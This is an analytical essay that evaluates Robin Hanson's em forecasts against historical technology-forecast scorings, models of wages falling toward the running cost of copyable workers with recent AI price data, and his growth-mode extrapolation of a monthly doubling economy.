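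Hanson was wrong about which technology would come first, so these precedents help his case most if forecasters who got a date or a device wrong still described the consequences well. Many of his claims are about wages, families and politics, so it also matters whether forecasters have done worse on social questions than on technical ones.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. It lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, on a scale from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met this standard, according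 to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The panel gave top ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Hanson reports this result as 80% correct for computing and communication and 50% for other technology. Those figures cannot both be right if the overall accuracy was 45%, because any weighted average of 80% and 50% is at least 50%. If the computing figure is correct, the other forecasts must have averaged less than 45%.

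Even the 45% is hard to interpret because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation seemed, so we can't tell how many of the successes were obvious at the time. He is more certain that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates.

The high score for computing may reflect the field more than the forecasters' skill. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argues that someone who in 1966 had projected forward the recent pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, and that electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little. Building an em requires brain science as well as computing, and brain science has lagged behind.

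### Forecasts with dates

Steven Charbonneau and colleagues scored the thousand forecasts by comparing the date predicted for each milestone with the date it happened. In a related paper, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when it would happen.

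In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, who had worked on both studies, scored forecasts made at least ten years ahead. She took them from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, United Nations population projections and *Limits to Growth*. She counted a forecast as a success if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast period. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

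Of the 423 forecasts in one analysis, 152 (36%) succeeded. Kahn and Wiener got 12 of 32 right. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than ten-year forecasts.

Mullins's test doesn't support her conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess. She calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and then checked whether any method did significantly worse. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, which is close enough to 21% that the shortfall could be bad luck, but this is no evidence that the experts beat guessing. Her tests came from the team's earlier studies, so Hanson's claim that the thousand forecasts beat chance under many methods may have the same weakness.

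Extrapolating numerical trends did clearly beat guessing, with a success rate of 49%. But for most of his conclusions Hanson has no trend to extrapolate, because ems don't exist yet and there is no data on things like their wages. His method is closer to two others on Mullins's list: formal models, which succeeded 38% of the time, and scenarios, which succeeded 31%.

### How strictly to grade

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted the track record of people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for getting it right. He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb used only their nonfiction and sorted the predictions into right, wrong, and a third group for ambiguous cases and near misses. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky counted only predictions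 that looked at least thirty years ahead and left out the third group. Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions exactly as written. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. He argues that Karnofsky should have counted near misses as misses, and that Arb gave credit for statements that predicted nothing, such as a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional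 sport.

Luu's first objection makes only a modest difference. Karnofsky's tables list 171 right and 218 wrong predictions for the three writers together, a success rate of 44%. Counting all 69 ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong lowers the rate to 37%. Most of the remaining gap must come from stricter reading of the predictions or from the choice of people, and nobody has had both graders score the same full set.

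Kurzweil's record shows how much the grader matters. One of his business partners credited him with 86% accuracy, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu graded the predictions on that list and got 7%. Graders can disagree even when they use the same rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model regrade one of Asimov's articles on Arb's scale. The model gave the same score as Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out.

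Luu also found that the worst forecasters tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* describes a similar result from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts who used one analytical tool in many domains did worse than a random guesser. Hanson is hard to classify because he relies heavily on competition but also borrows from many fields. Most of those fields are not his own, so Luu's complaint about superficial knowledge applies to some chapters more than others.

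### Social and technical predictions

Arb also sorted predictions by subject and dropped any unrelated to technology. Some were about what a technology would be able to do, and the rest were about how technology would affect the economy or culture, which is much closer to what Hanson tries to predict. Subtracting the first group from Karnofsky's totals gives a score for the second.

| Writer | What technology could do | Effects on the economy and culture |
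|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 right (51%) | 61 of 173 right (35%) |

All three writers did worse on social effects. These figures count against Hanson, but they don't show why the social predictions failed. A prediction about daily life in a Moon colony is wrong if nobody builds the colony, even if the writer understood how colonists would live. The social predictions may also have been harder.

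In Mullins's results, economic forecasts did worst, with 17 of 91 succeeding, compared with 47 of 128 for technology and 56 of 135 for population. Population forecasts are social too, but they are easier because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. Many of the economic forecasts gave a figure, such as average growth over a decade. Hanson's claim that copying would push wages down gives only a direction, and Mullins's scores are little evidence of how well economists predict direction.

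The oldest of Hanson's precedents covers both kinds of prediction. John Elfreth Watkins, a civil engineer and museum curator, asked leading American scientists and scholars what would happen in their fields by 2001. In *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years*, Watkins (1900) reported that photographs would be telegraphed from any distance, wireless telephones would span the world, and cars would be cheaper than horses. He also expected Mexico to join the United States and the letters C, X and Q to disappear from everyday English.

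Alexander accepts only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. When Watkins was right, he had usually predicted that people would have a technology slightly beyond what already existed. But he also made technical mistakes, such as predicting peas as large as beets, so his list doesn't show that only social predictions fail. BBC News' *Ten 100-year predictions that came true* lists successes without showing how many other predictions failed, which can give such a record a better reputation than it deserves.

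Alexander draws a more specific warning from Watkins's prediction that the letters C, X and Q would be dropped because they were unnecessary. Hanson often reasons in a similar way, expecting competition to push future societies towards efficient institutions. Competition among firms is much stronger than any pressure to reform spelling, but governments, families and religions can stay inefficient for a long time.

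### Wrong dates and wrong devices

Forecast events often happen outside the predicted period. Mullins found that 236 of her 423 forecast events had happened, 152 within the allowed period and 84 too early or too late. This is relevant to whether ems might still arrive one day, but it doesn't show whether anyone had foreseen the events' effects, because her rules exclude causal forecasts, which predict what one event will bring about. Most of Hanson's claims are causal.

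The evidence on consequences therefore comes from individual cases. Dixon and Watkins each got a technology right but an important consequence wrong. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would get much cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 people would have a great many of them at home. They bought mobile phones instead. Watkins foresaw the spread of the car, but according to the transcription in Playing in the World Game's *Predictions from 1900*, he expected city traffic to move into tunnels or onto high trestles, leaving the streets silent. He also correctly predicted that aircraft would become weapons, but thought they would never compete with ships and trains for passengers.

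Some Microsoft memos from the 1990s are a more encouraging case. Luu reports that executives there expected the web browser to become a more important platform than any operating system. They gave no clear dates, but he thinks their general picture was remarkably accurate, and he credits their detailed knowledge of the industry. However, he chose the memos from memory after everyone on his original list had done badly, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed.

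Xanadu, the software project Hanson worked on from 1984 to 1993, is the closest match to his own situation. Its founder, Ted Nelson, wanted a worldwide library of linked documents in which no link would ever break and authors would keep their rights. By 1995, when Wolf published *The Curse of Xanadu*, the project had spent thirty years without delivering this library, and the Web was taking its place. Nelson said in 1999 that the Web "works differently, but has the same penetration" (quoted in *The Magical Place of Literary Memory™*). The group had foreseen that linked documents would be important but had bet on the wrong system, much as Hanson foresaw cheap copyable workers and bet on ems.

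Other expectations failed because the Web lacked Xanadu's special features. According to Elon University's archive of early internet predictions, Nelson believed in 1991 that such a system would automatically settle most legal disputes over rights to published material. The Web had no built-in way of tracking who owned what, and people still fight over copyright. Stevens (2023) writes in *Code and Critique* that Nelson has long regarded the Web as a deeply problematic version of his ideas.

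The em forecasts that need a human mind inside the machine could fail in the same way. But Xanadu is one case, and Hanson chose it knowing how things had turned out. A fairer test would have outsiders grade everything the group wrote before the Web spread. *Some links* (2006), a post on an early hypertext developer's blog, links to two examples, a 1990 article on how information would flow through such a system and a paper on the system's implications for society.

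### Forecasting a number and describing a society

Alexander objects mainly that all the precedents except Watkins looked only ten to thirty years ahead, and that most of the predictions were simple numerical estimates. A forecaster can estimate battery prices, for example, by extending a curve, because costs tend to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. This doesn't require knowing who will buy the batteries or what they will do with them. A description of em society also has to be right about who will use the technology and how.

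A mistake also affects more of a forecast when its parts depend on each other. Kahn and Wiener could be wrong about hibernation and still be right about lasers, because the items on their list had little to do with one another. Hanson's conclusions share assumptions, such as that employers can't redesign ems, so whole chapters may be right or wrong together. Counting correct predictions one by one, as Albright and Arb did, would not reveal that dependence.

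Better evidence would come from other books that assumed one new technology and predicted the whole society that would result. Someone would have to choose the books before checking their accuracy, keep those whose technology arrived, and grade only their predictions about its effects. None of the scorings Hanson cites did this, nor did the later ones by Karnofsky, Luu or Mullins.

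## The forecast that wages would fall to the cost of running a copy

Hanson expects ems to earn little more than their running cost. This forecast relies mainly on workers being cheap to copy. AI agents are cheap to copy and companies already sell their work, so we can examine the forecast without ems. It also covers ordinary people, whose pay would fall wherever a copy could do the same job.

### The contract lawyer

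The argument comes from the 1994 essay's story about an em who practises contract law. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. Hanson supposes that she is indifferent to having more people like herself around, that she will keep her job and her spouse, and that the copy will start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. A lender might even pay for the copy's hardware, and if wages were high enough, the copy could repay the loan and still be glad to exist.

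Suppose that a copy needs $3 an hour, including loan repayments, and that contract lawyers earn $50. A copy would earn far more than it needs, so an em contract lawyer agrees to be copied, and then agrees again. Each copy adds to the supply of legal work, which lowers the wage. Another copy is still worth making at $20 an hour, and even at $4, so she stops only when the wage reaches $3. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, but anyone who needs more than $3 an hour has lost the work. Most ems might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but the wage would still fall if a few accepted, provided there were too many of them to agree among themselves to keep it up.

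Let *w* be the hourly wage, *m* the lowest hourly wage that a willing copy needs, and D(*w*) the number of hours that customers buy at wage *w*. Copies multiply while *w* > *m*, so the wage settles at *m* and the hours worked at D(*m*). If demand then rises, the number of copies grows and the wage stays the same. Among humans, a surge in demand for lawyers can raise their pay for years, because new lawyers take years to train.

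Hanson expects wages to stay a little above the bare cost of hardware and energy, because an em with no rest or comfort might produce too little to cover even that cost. He measures wages by what an em produces, so the result is the same whatever speed the em runs at.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if copying is cheap, suppliers compete, customers accept one copy's work in place of another's, and nothing limits the number of copies.

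Competition is perhaps the least secure of these conditions. Hanson expected some families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, to control prices. If one family had the only good contract lawyer, it could hold the wage at $20 by refusing to make more copies of her.

A legal limit on copies would also keep wages up, although Hanson thought a ban in one country would only delay the fall in wages until another country allowed copying. But if factories cannot make enough hardware, its owners can raise the rent until it takes nearly everything the lawyer earns. Her wage still equals her running cost, but that cost is now $20, and the hardware owners collect the extra $17.

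Copies may also be poor substitutes in some kinds of work. Hanson thought that a large family of copies might think too much alike to do well in creative trades. He expected early ems to lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. He also thought that even office workers learn mostly by watching colleagues, which would slow ems down.

### Who pays for the training

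Somebody also has to train the first lawyer. Suppose that this costs $60 million, that running a copy costs $3 an hour, and that all the copies together will work 20 million hours, or about 10,000 copies working for a year. The break-even price is

running cost + training cost / total hours = $3 + $60 million / 20 million = $6 an hour

The marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more hour, is still $3. At any price between $3 and $6, each extra hour brings in more than it costs, but the firm never recovers all of its $60 million. If the copies could find 40 million hours of work, the break-even price would fall to $4.50.

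Now suppose that two firms have each trained an equally good lawyer. Each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until the price reaches the running cost of $3, and neither recovers what it spent on training. A firm that foresees this may decide not to train a second lawyer, which leaves the first firm free to charge more than $6. Competition strong enough to push pay down to running cost can therefore discourage firms from training skilled copies.

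Hanson saw this problem and compared it to selling software. He expected some em labour to sell for substantially more than its marginal cost so that sellers could recover the cost of training. He also worried about piracy, because anyone who stole one trained copy could sell her work for $3 an hour without paying for her training. The difference between $3 and $6 would go to whoever paid for the training, who might not be the em.

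### Machines that help workers before they replace them

For two centuries, machines have taken over jobs while wages have risen. Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a growth model to show how both could happen and why wages might stop rising. The model's economy has many types of job, and each adds more to output when people or machines do the other jobs well. Computers first take the jobs where people's advantage over them is smallest, then take others as hardware gets cheaper.

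If *b* is the share of job types that computers do, the human wage is

*w* = ρ × (Y / H) × (1 − *b*)

where Y is total output, H is the number of human workers and ρ is a constant. Automation raises output per worker but leaves people with fewer types of job. Suppose that computers go from 20% to 30% of job types and output per worker rises by 20%. The wage changes by a factor of 1.2 × 0.7/0.8, a rise of 5%. If computers instead go from 80% to 90% with the same gain in output, the factor is 1.2 × 0.1/0.2, and the wage falls by 40%.

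The switch could be quick. Hanson supposes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large three quarters of the way along the job scale as it is one quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but people's share of job types falls by two thirds, so under the formula wages fall by about a quarter.

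The model also links human pay to the cost of running a computer. A person earns what a computer earns multiplied by the person's productivity advantage in the job where the two are equally cost-effective. If people are never more than ten times as productive as a computer, and computer time costs 50 cents an hour, human wages cannot stay above $5 an hour. Wages can keep rising only if people's advantage has no upper limit or if customers place a special value on being served by a human. Hanson noted that he did not consider new kinds of jobs. The model also predicts much faster economic growth, so wages could collapse during an economic boom.

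### From an em's wage to an agent's price

An AI agent draws no wage and has no minimum standard of living, and nobody asks for its consent before copying it. For agents, Hanson's result becomes a claim about the price of their work, which competition should push towards running cost plus enough to recover training costs. The margin between price and running cost may go to the company that trained the model or to the owners of the hardware, or competition may pass it on to customers as lower prices.

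The lawyer's accounts carry over quite well to AI. A developer pays once to train a model, then pays for computing each time someone uses it. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that serving more customers spreads the training cost but not the computing cost.

Hanson's assumptions about who can make copies fit AI agents less well. In the 1994 story, the lawyer could agree to be copied, and so could any other willing lawyer. Only someone who holds the trained model can copy an AI agent, and many developers keep their best models private. Others publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The market for these models is the closest present match to Hanson's assumptions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) argues that their sellers should charge little more than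 the cost of the hardware.

### What has happened to prices

Gundlach and colleagues collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what each model cost to run on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, so a job that cost $10 one year would cost $1 to $2 the next. The rate varied widely. On the science test, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI prices were falling 13-fold a year.

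*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu matched 21,024 listed prices to a scale of model capability and calculated the price per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Nearly all the decline came in 2025, and the central estimate shows no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

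The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues followed the models with the best combinations of price and score, while Zhu averaged over the whole market and covered a later period. The price per token can also fall faster than the price of a completed task, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell at all, though he had token counts from only one date. The evidence for a large fall in prices over 2024 and 2025 is strong, but it is less clear that the fall continued in 2026.

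In Zhu's data, the listed price of any one model dropped by only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose. Capability became cheaper because companies released better models at prices close to the old ones. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, mostly because of new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. Hanson's lawyer would earn less as her copies multiplied, whereas sellers of AI have mostly held their prices and offered better work. However, list prices leave out discounts, so large customers may have paid less.

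The best models have not become cheap to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the most capable models available at any time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year as developers made them larger and had them reason for longer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists input prices from one cent to $150 per million tokens, so buyers were still paying far more for some models than for others.

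### Who keeps the margin

Hanson's forecast is about the gap between price and running cost, so a falling price alone does not confirm it. If an agent's running cost falls from $3 to 30 cents an hour and its price falls from $6 to 60 cents, customers pay a tenth of what they did, but the seller still charges twice the running cost.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the price fall by comparing open-weight models with private ones, whose sellers have more power to set prices. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. Competition and cheaper hardware each contributed less. Some mid-range private models did drop suddenly in price while similar open models did not, and the researchers suspect competition was the cause. Most of the measured fall therefore seems to come from lower running costs rather than shrinking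 margins.

Profit margins on a fixed level of ability may not last long. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Suppose the firm in the earlier example expects a free rival to its lawyer after one year and expects to sell 10 million hours in that year. It must charge $9 an hour to recover $60 million, and after that year competition will push the price towards $3. Hanson's reasoning would lead us to expect high prices for new models and very low prices for old ones when suppliers keep retraining.

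A seller can also lose money while charging well above running cost. If the firm in the original example charged $5 an hour and its copies worked 20 million hours, it would take in $100 million against costs of $120 million. It would lose $20 million even though it charged $2 an hour more than its running cost. A loss in an AI company's accounts therefore doesn't show that its prices have fallen to running cost. Checking that would require separating the cost of serving customers from the cost of training and research.

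When chips are scarce, their owners can take much of the margin, as they did in the lawyer's case. But supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If chips are plentiful and several developers still offer similar models, prices should move closer to running cost.

But the number of competitors could fall. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that agents produce training data as they work, and that a firm can apply whatever it learns to every copy at once. The largest firm might then have the lowest costs and keep growing until it had few rivals. They also describe experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Prices could then stay well above running cost, which would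 be only the lowest price a seller could accept.

### When people's wages hold up

People's wages need not be low when agents are cheap, because people can move to tasks that machines cannot do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. It divides work into very small tasks, all of which the economy needs. When machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their work becomes more valuable as long as there are plenty of machines to do the automated tasks. If automation spreads faster than companies can build machines, people must keep doing tasks that machines could do, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

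A simple version of the model in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows how the race works. Suppose a machine can do as much of any automated task as one person, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half). The table gives the resulting wage, where 1 is a worker's output when no tasks are automated.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 3 machines per worker | Wage with 9 machines per worker |
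|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With three machines per worker, the wage more than doubles, then loses the whole gain while a quarter of the tasks still need people. With nine machines per worker, the wage is still high at that point and collapses later. It ends where it started only because the example treats one machine as equal to one worker. Trammell and Korinek warn that we cannot tell from present data how high the wage would be after full automation.

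Korinek and Suh show that wages can rise forever if enough tasks are always too complex for machines, but must collapse if task complexity has an upper limit and machines reach it. They favour neither case in the model, though they note that the brain's computing power is finite. In one of their scenarios, wages collapse early as AI rapidly automates office work, then rise again once companies have built enough capital to make human labour scarce.

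*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all work and that computing power will grow without limit. Wages then settle at or below the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. If replacing a nurse would take $40 of computing an hour, no employer will pay the nurse more than that. This is Hanson's result, except that the cost of replacing a person could be high.

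Restrepo separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, from work it doesn't depend on, such as live performance. He expects machines to do at least part of everything in the first group. People might keep some jobs in the second group, but their pay would not keep up with the economy, because employers would switch to computers if it rose above the cost of replacing them. Hanson, like Korinek and Suh, is more hopeful about such jobs, allowing that people may insist on a human waiter or judge even when a machine would do the job as well. Restrepo thinks that enough computing could make up for a missing human touch, and asks who would deny a sick child a vastly better machine doctor. People might answer differently about judges.

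Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up no lower than before. If one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they produced in the past. If that were more than their wages in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. The argument relies on computing and human skill being the only scarce resources. As Restrepo acknowledges, people in the zone would also need land and energy, and the AI economy would bid up the price of both.

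Trammell and Korinek work out how a fixed supply of land affects wages. If technology improves only the machines, wages rise as long as land's share of income is small enough relative to how easily machines replace people. With a land share of 5%, wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. Economists usually put today's elasticity at 1 or below. Ems would be almost perfect substitutes for people, so the condition fails and wages fall. AI agents that are very good at some jobs and poor at others are much less perfect substitutes, which gives people a better chance of sharing in the gains.

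### New jobs and how to test the forecast

Hanson's 2001 model left out new kinds of job. Trammell and Korinek cite research showing that new work, such as web development and data science, has so far partly made up for the work that automation took away. They doubt that new jobs can protect people forever, because people have a limited set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new jobs too. Korinek and Suh make a similar point about prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models. The job is new, but it combines abilities people already had, such as deciding what they want, reading the result and judging whether to try again.

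Trammell and Korinek also report that AI has so far narrowed productivity differences between workers in some fields, including coding and customer service, and widened them in others, such as debating and entrepreneurship in developing countries. These findings bear only indirectly on Hanson's forecast. A tool that helps beginners catch up might raise their pay or make experienced workers easier to replace.

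Counts of jobs and hires cannot directly test whether wages fall to the cost of running a copy, because people still do many of the tasks in the occupations counted. A rise in average wages would not refute Hanson's forecast either, because his 2001 model predicts that wages rise as long as machines do a small share of jobs.

A better test would look at single tasks for which customers accept an agent's work without a person checking it. If an agent drafts a standard contract for $2 and clients sign it without having a lawyer read it, the fee for a lawyer to draft the same contract should fall towards $2, with lawyers who need more giving up that work. If clients keep paying much more for the lawyer's version, the two versions are not close substitutes, and the 1994 argument does not apply to that task.

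## The forecast that the economy would double every month

In Hanson's scenario, cheap copying lowers wages and lets the workforce grow as fast as factories can build hardware. He therefore expects the em economy to grow far faster than ours, and his working estimate in *The Age of Em* is a doubling time of one month. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year. The real world economy took nineteen years to double after 2000 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

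Hanson gives two arguments for this forecast: an extrapolation from past eras and an estimate of how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. Neither depends on copying brains, so the forecast could hold for AI agents even though ems have not arrived.

### Growth modes since two million BC

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) treats history as a series of growth modes, long periods when the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. Hanson started from estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody measured output in prehistory, so De Long inferred it from population, on the grounds that consumption per person barely changed for most of history. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points from two million BC to the present.

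He first tried adding exponential curves together. In such a sum, a fast-growing curve starts out too small to notice and eventually outgrows the rest. He needed four curves, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era. It seemed to be there only because the shift from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows. He then combined the curves with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

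C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here *x* is the old mode's contribution, *y* is the new mode's, and *a* controls how sharply one gives way to the other. If *a* is 1, the formula is a plain sum. If *a* is very large, output is close to the larger of the two contributions, and growth switches abruptly from one mode to the other. The switch is very slow if *a* is close to zero. At any moment the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with weight y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new one.

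This version needed only three curves. The table shows the results in the revision of May 2000.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times the doubling time had halved since the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 |

The entry of 7.3 for hunting is a comparison with the evolution of animal brains, the largest of which had doubled in size about every 34 million years. The fitted value of *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to hunters and farmers competing for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming improved each other.

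If the next mode speeds growth up by as much as the earlier ones did, the doubling time will halve another 7.2 to 7.9 times. Since 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, the next doubling time would be between

329 / 2^7.9 ≈ 1.4 weeks and 329 / 2^7.2 ≈ 2.2 weeks

Hanson's own figures, calculated before rounding, are 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He put the doubling time at "roughly two weeks or less" in the final version of December 2000, in a passage Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*. But he also became a little more cautious. In May he had written that the world would "likely" see such a change within a century, and in December he changed this to "could". In the final abstract, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. His book gives a range of one week to one month for this method.

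### How firm the two-week figure is

Much of the precision in Hanson's estimate, which he called remarkable, comes from his choice of formula. The plain sum of four curves has the same number of adjustable parameters and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7% for his formula. The plain sum gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. When Hanson first announced the idea on a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), his range was one month to four years.

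The results for the earliest period are also unstable. A draft table quoted in another mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, gives a doubling time of 130,000 years where the May revision has 224,000, and adds an even slower mode before it. Growth sped up only about tenfold between those two modes. Another tenfold speedup would cut a doubling time of 6.3 years to about seven months.

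In the May revision, two rough guesses about population nearly determine the doubling time for the hunting era. They are about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Growing from the first to the second takes 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one about every 220,000 years, which is almost exactly the doubling time Hanson reports for hunting.

Hanson's figure for industry is a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of 11.6% a year, but the world economy has never doubled that quickly. He explained this by saying that the world was in the middle of a long transition and would reach its full industrial growth rate later. With *a* at 0.094, the transition is so gradual that growth would not reach 90% of that rate until the 2230s.

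The fit overestimated growth in the years since he published it. It implies that the economy would grow about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, becoming 2.7 times larger, but the economy only doubled, growing 3.7% a year. The plain sum, in which industry doubles output every 15 years, was also too high, implying a 2.4-fold increase.

If we take the observed nineteen years as industry's doubling time, growth sped up 48-fold from farming to industry. Another speedup of that size would give a doubling time of nearly five months, and one as large as the speedup from hunting to farming would give about four weeks. Hanson's forecast of one month is near the fast end of this range.

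Hanson's dates are less reliable than his growth rates, as he found when he refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The refitted model gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, which supports the model. But it put industry's takeover around 2060, so it predicted 22-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, and the actual growth was 37-fold. If each mode lasts for as many doublings of output as one of the last two, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996, before he finished the paper. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. In his 2001 paper on machine intelligence, he cited a median projection, with large uncertainties, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but this has not happened.

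### Separate modes or steady acceleration

The extrapolation also assumes that history divides into modes. Roodman fitted a model in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, it is

growth rate = s × y^B

where *y* is world output, *s* is a constant and *B* is about 0.55. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. If the next doubling took 13 years, the one after would take 9 and the one after that 6, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 41 years. Roodman's full model gives 2047 as the median year for output to become infinite.

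Roodman does not think that output can literally become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could take off or collapse. Forecasts made by extending such curves have a poor record. Roodman recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. A similar curve that Hanson fitted to his own data reached infinity in 2004.

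Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that data from before modern times are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that a single change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well. As far as he could tell, a widely used set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson took his figures after 10,000 BC from De Long, who used the same population series, so the criticism also applies to Hanson's farming mode. If there was only one real change, Hanson has only one past case on which to base his forecast.

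A reviewer of Garfinkel's draft defended steady acceleration in the comments. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were very noisy, but pointed out that three separate exponentials need more parameters and fit badly after 1500, when the data are best. He suggested that people take the three modes seriously mainly because of a folk belief in an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

Hanson admitted in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". He proposed checking the model against archaeology. The model predicts that growth rose smoothly from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, without the burst of human creativity that many researchers had placed 50,000 years ago. He cited a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that contained objects typical of much later sites. Such finds count against a sudden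 burst, but steady acceleration would also predict early, gradual beginnings.

In a report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), Tom Davidson describes a feedback loop that may have caused the acceleration. More people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children from about 1880, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Machines that could do people's work would restore the loop, because higher output would again pay for more workers.

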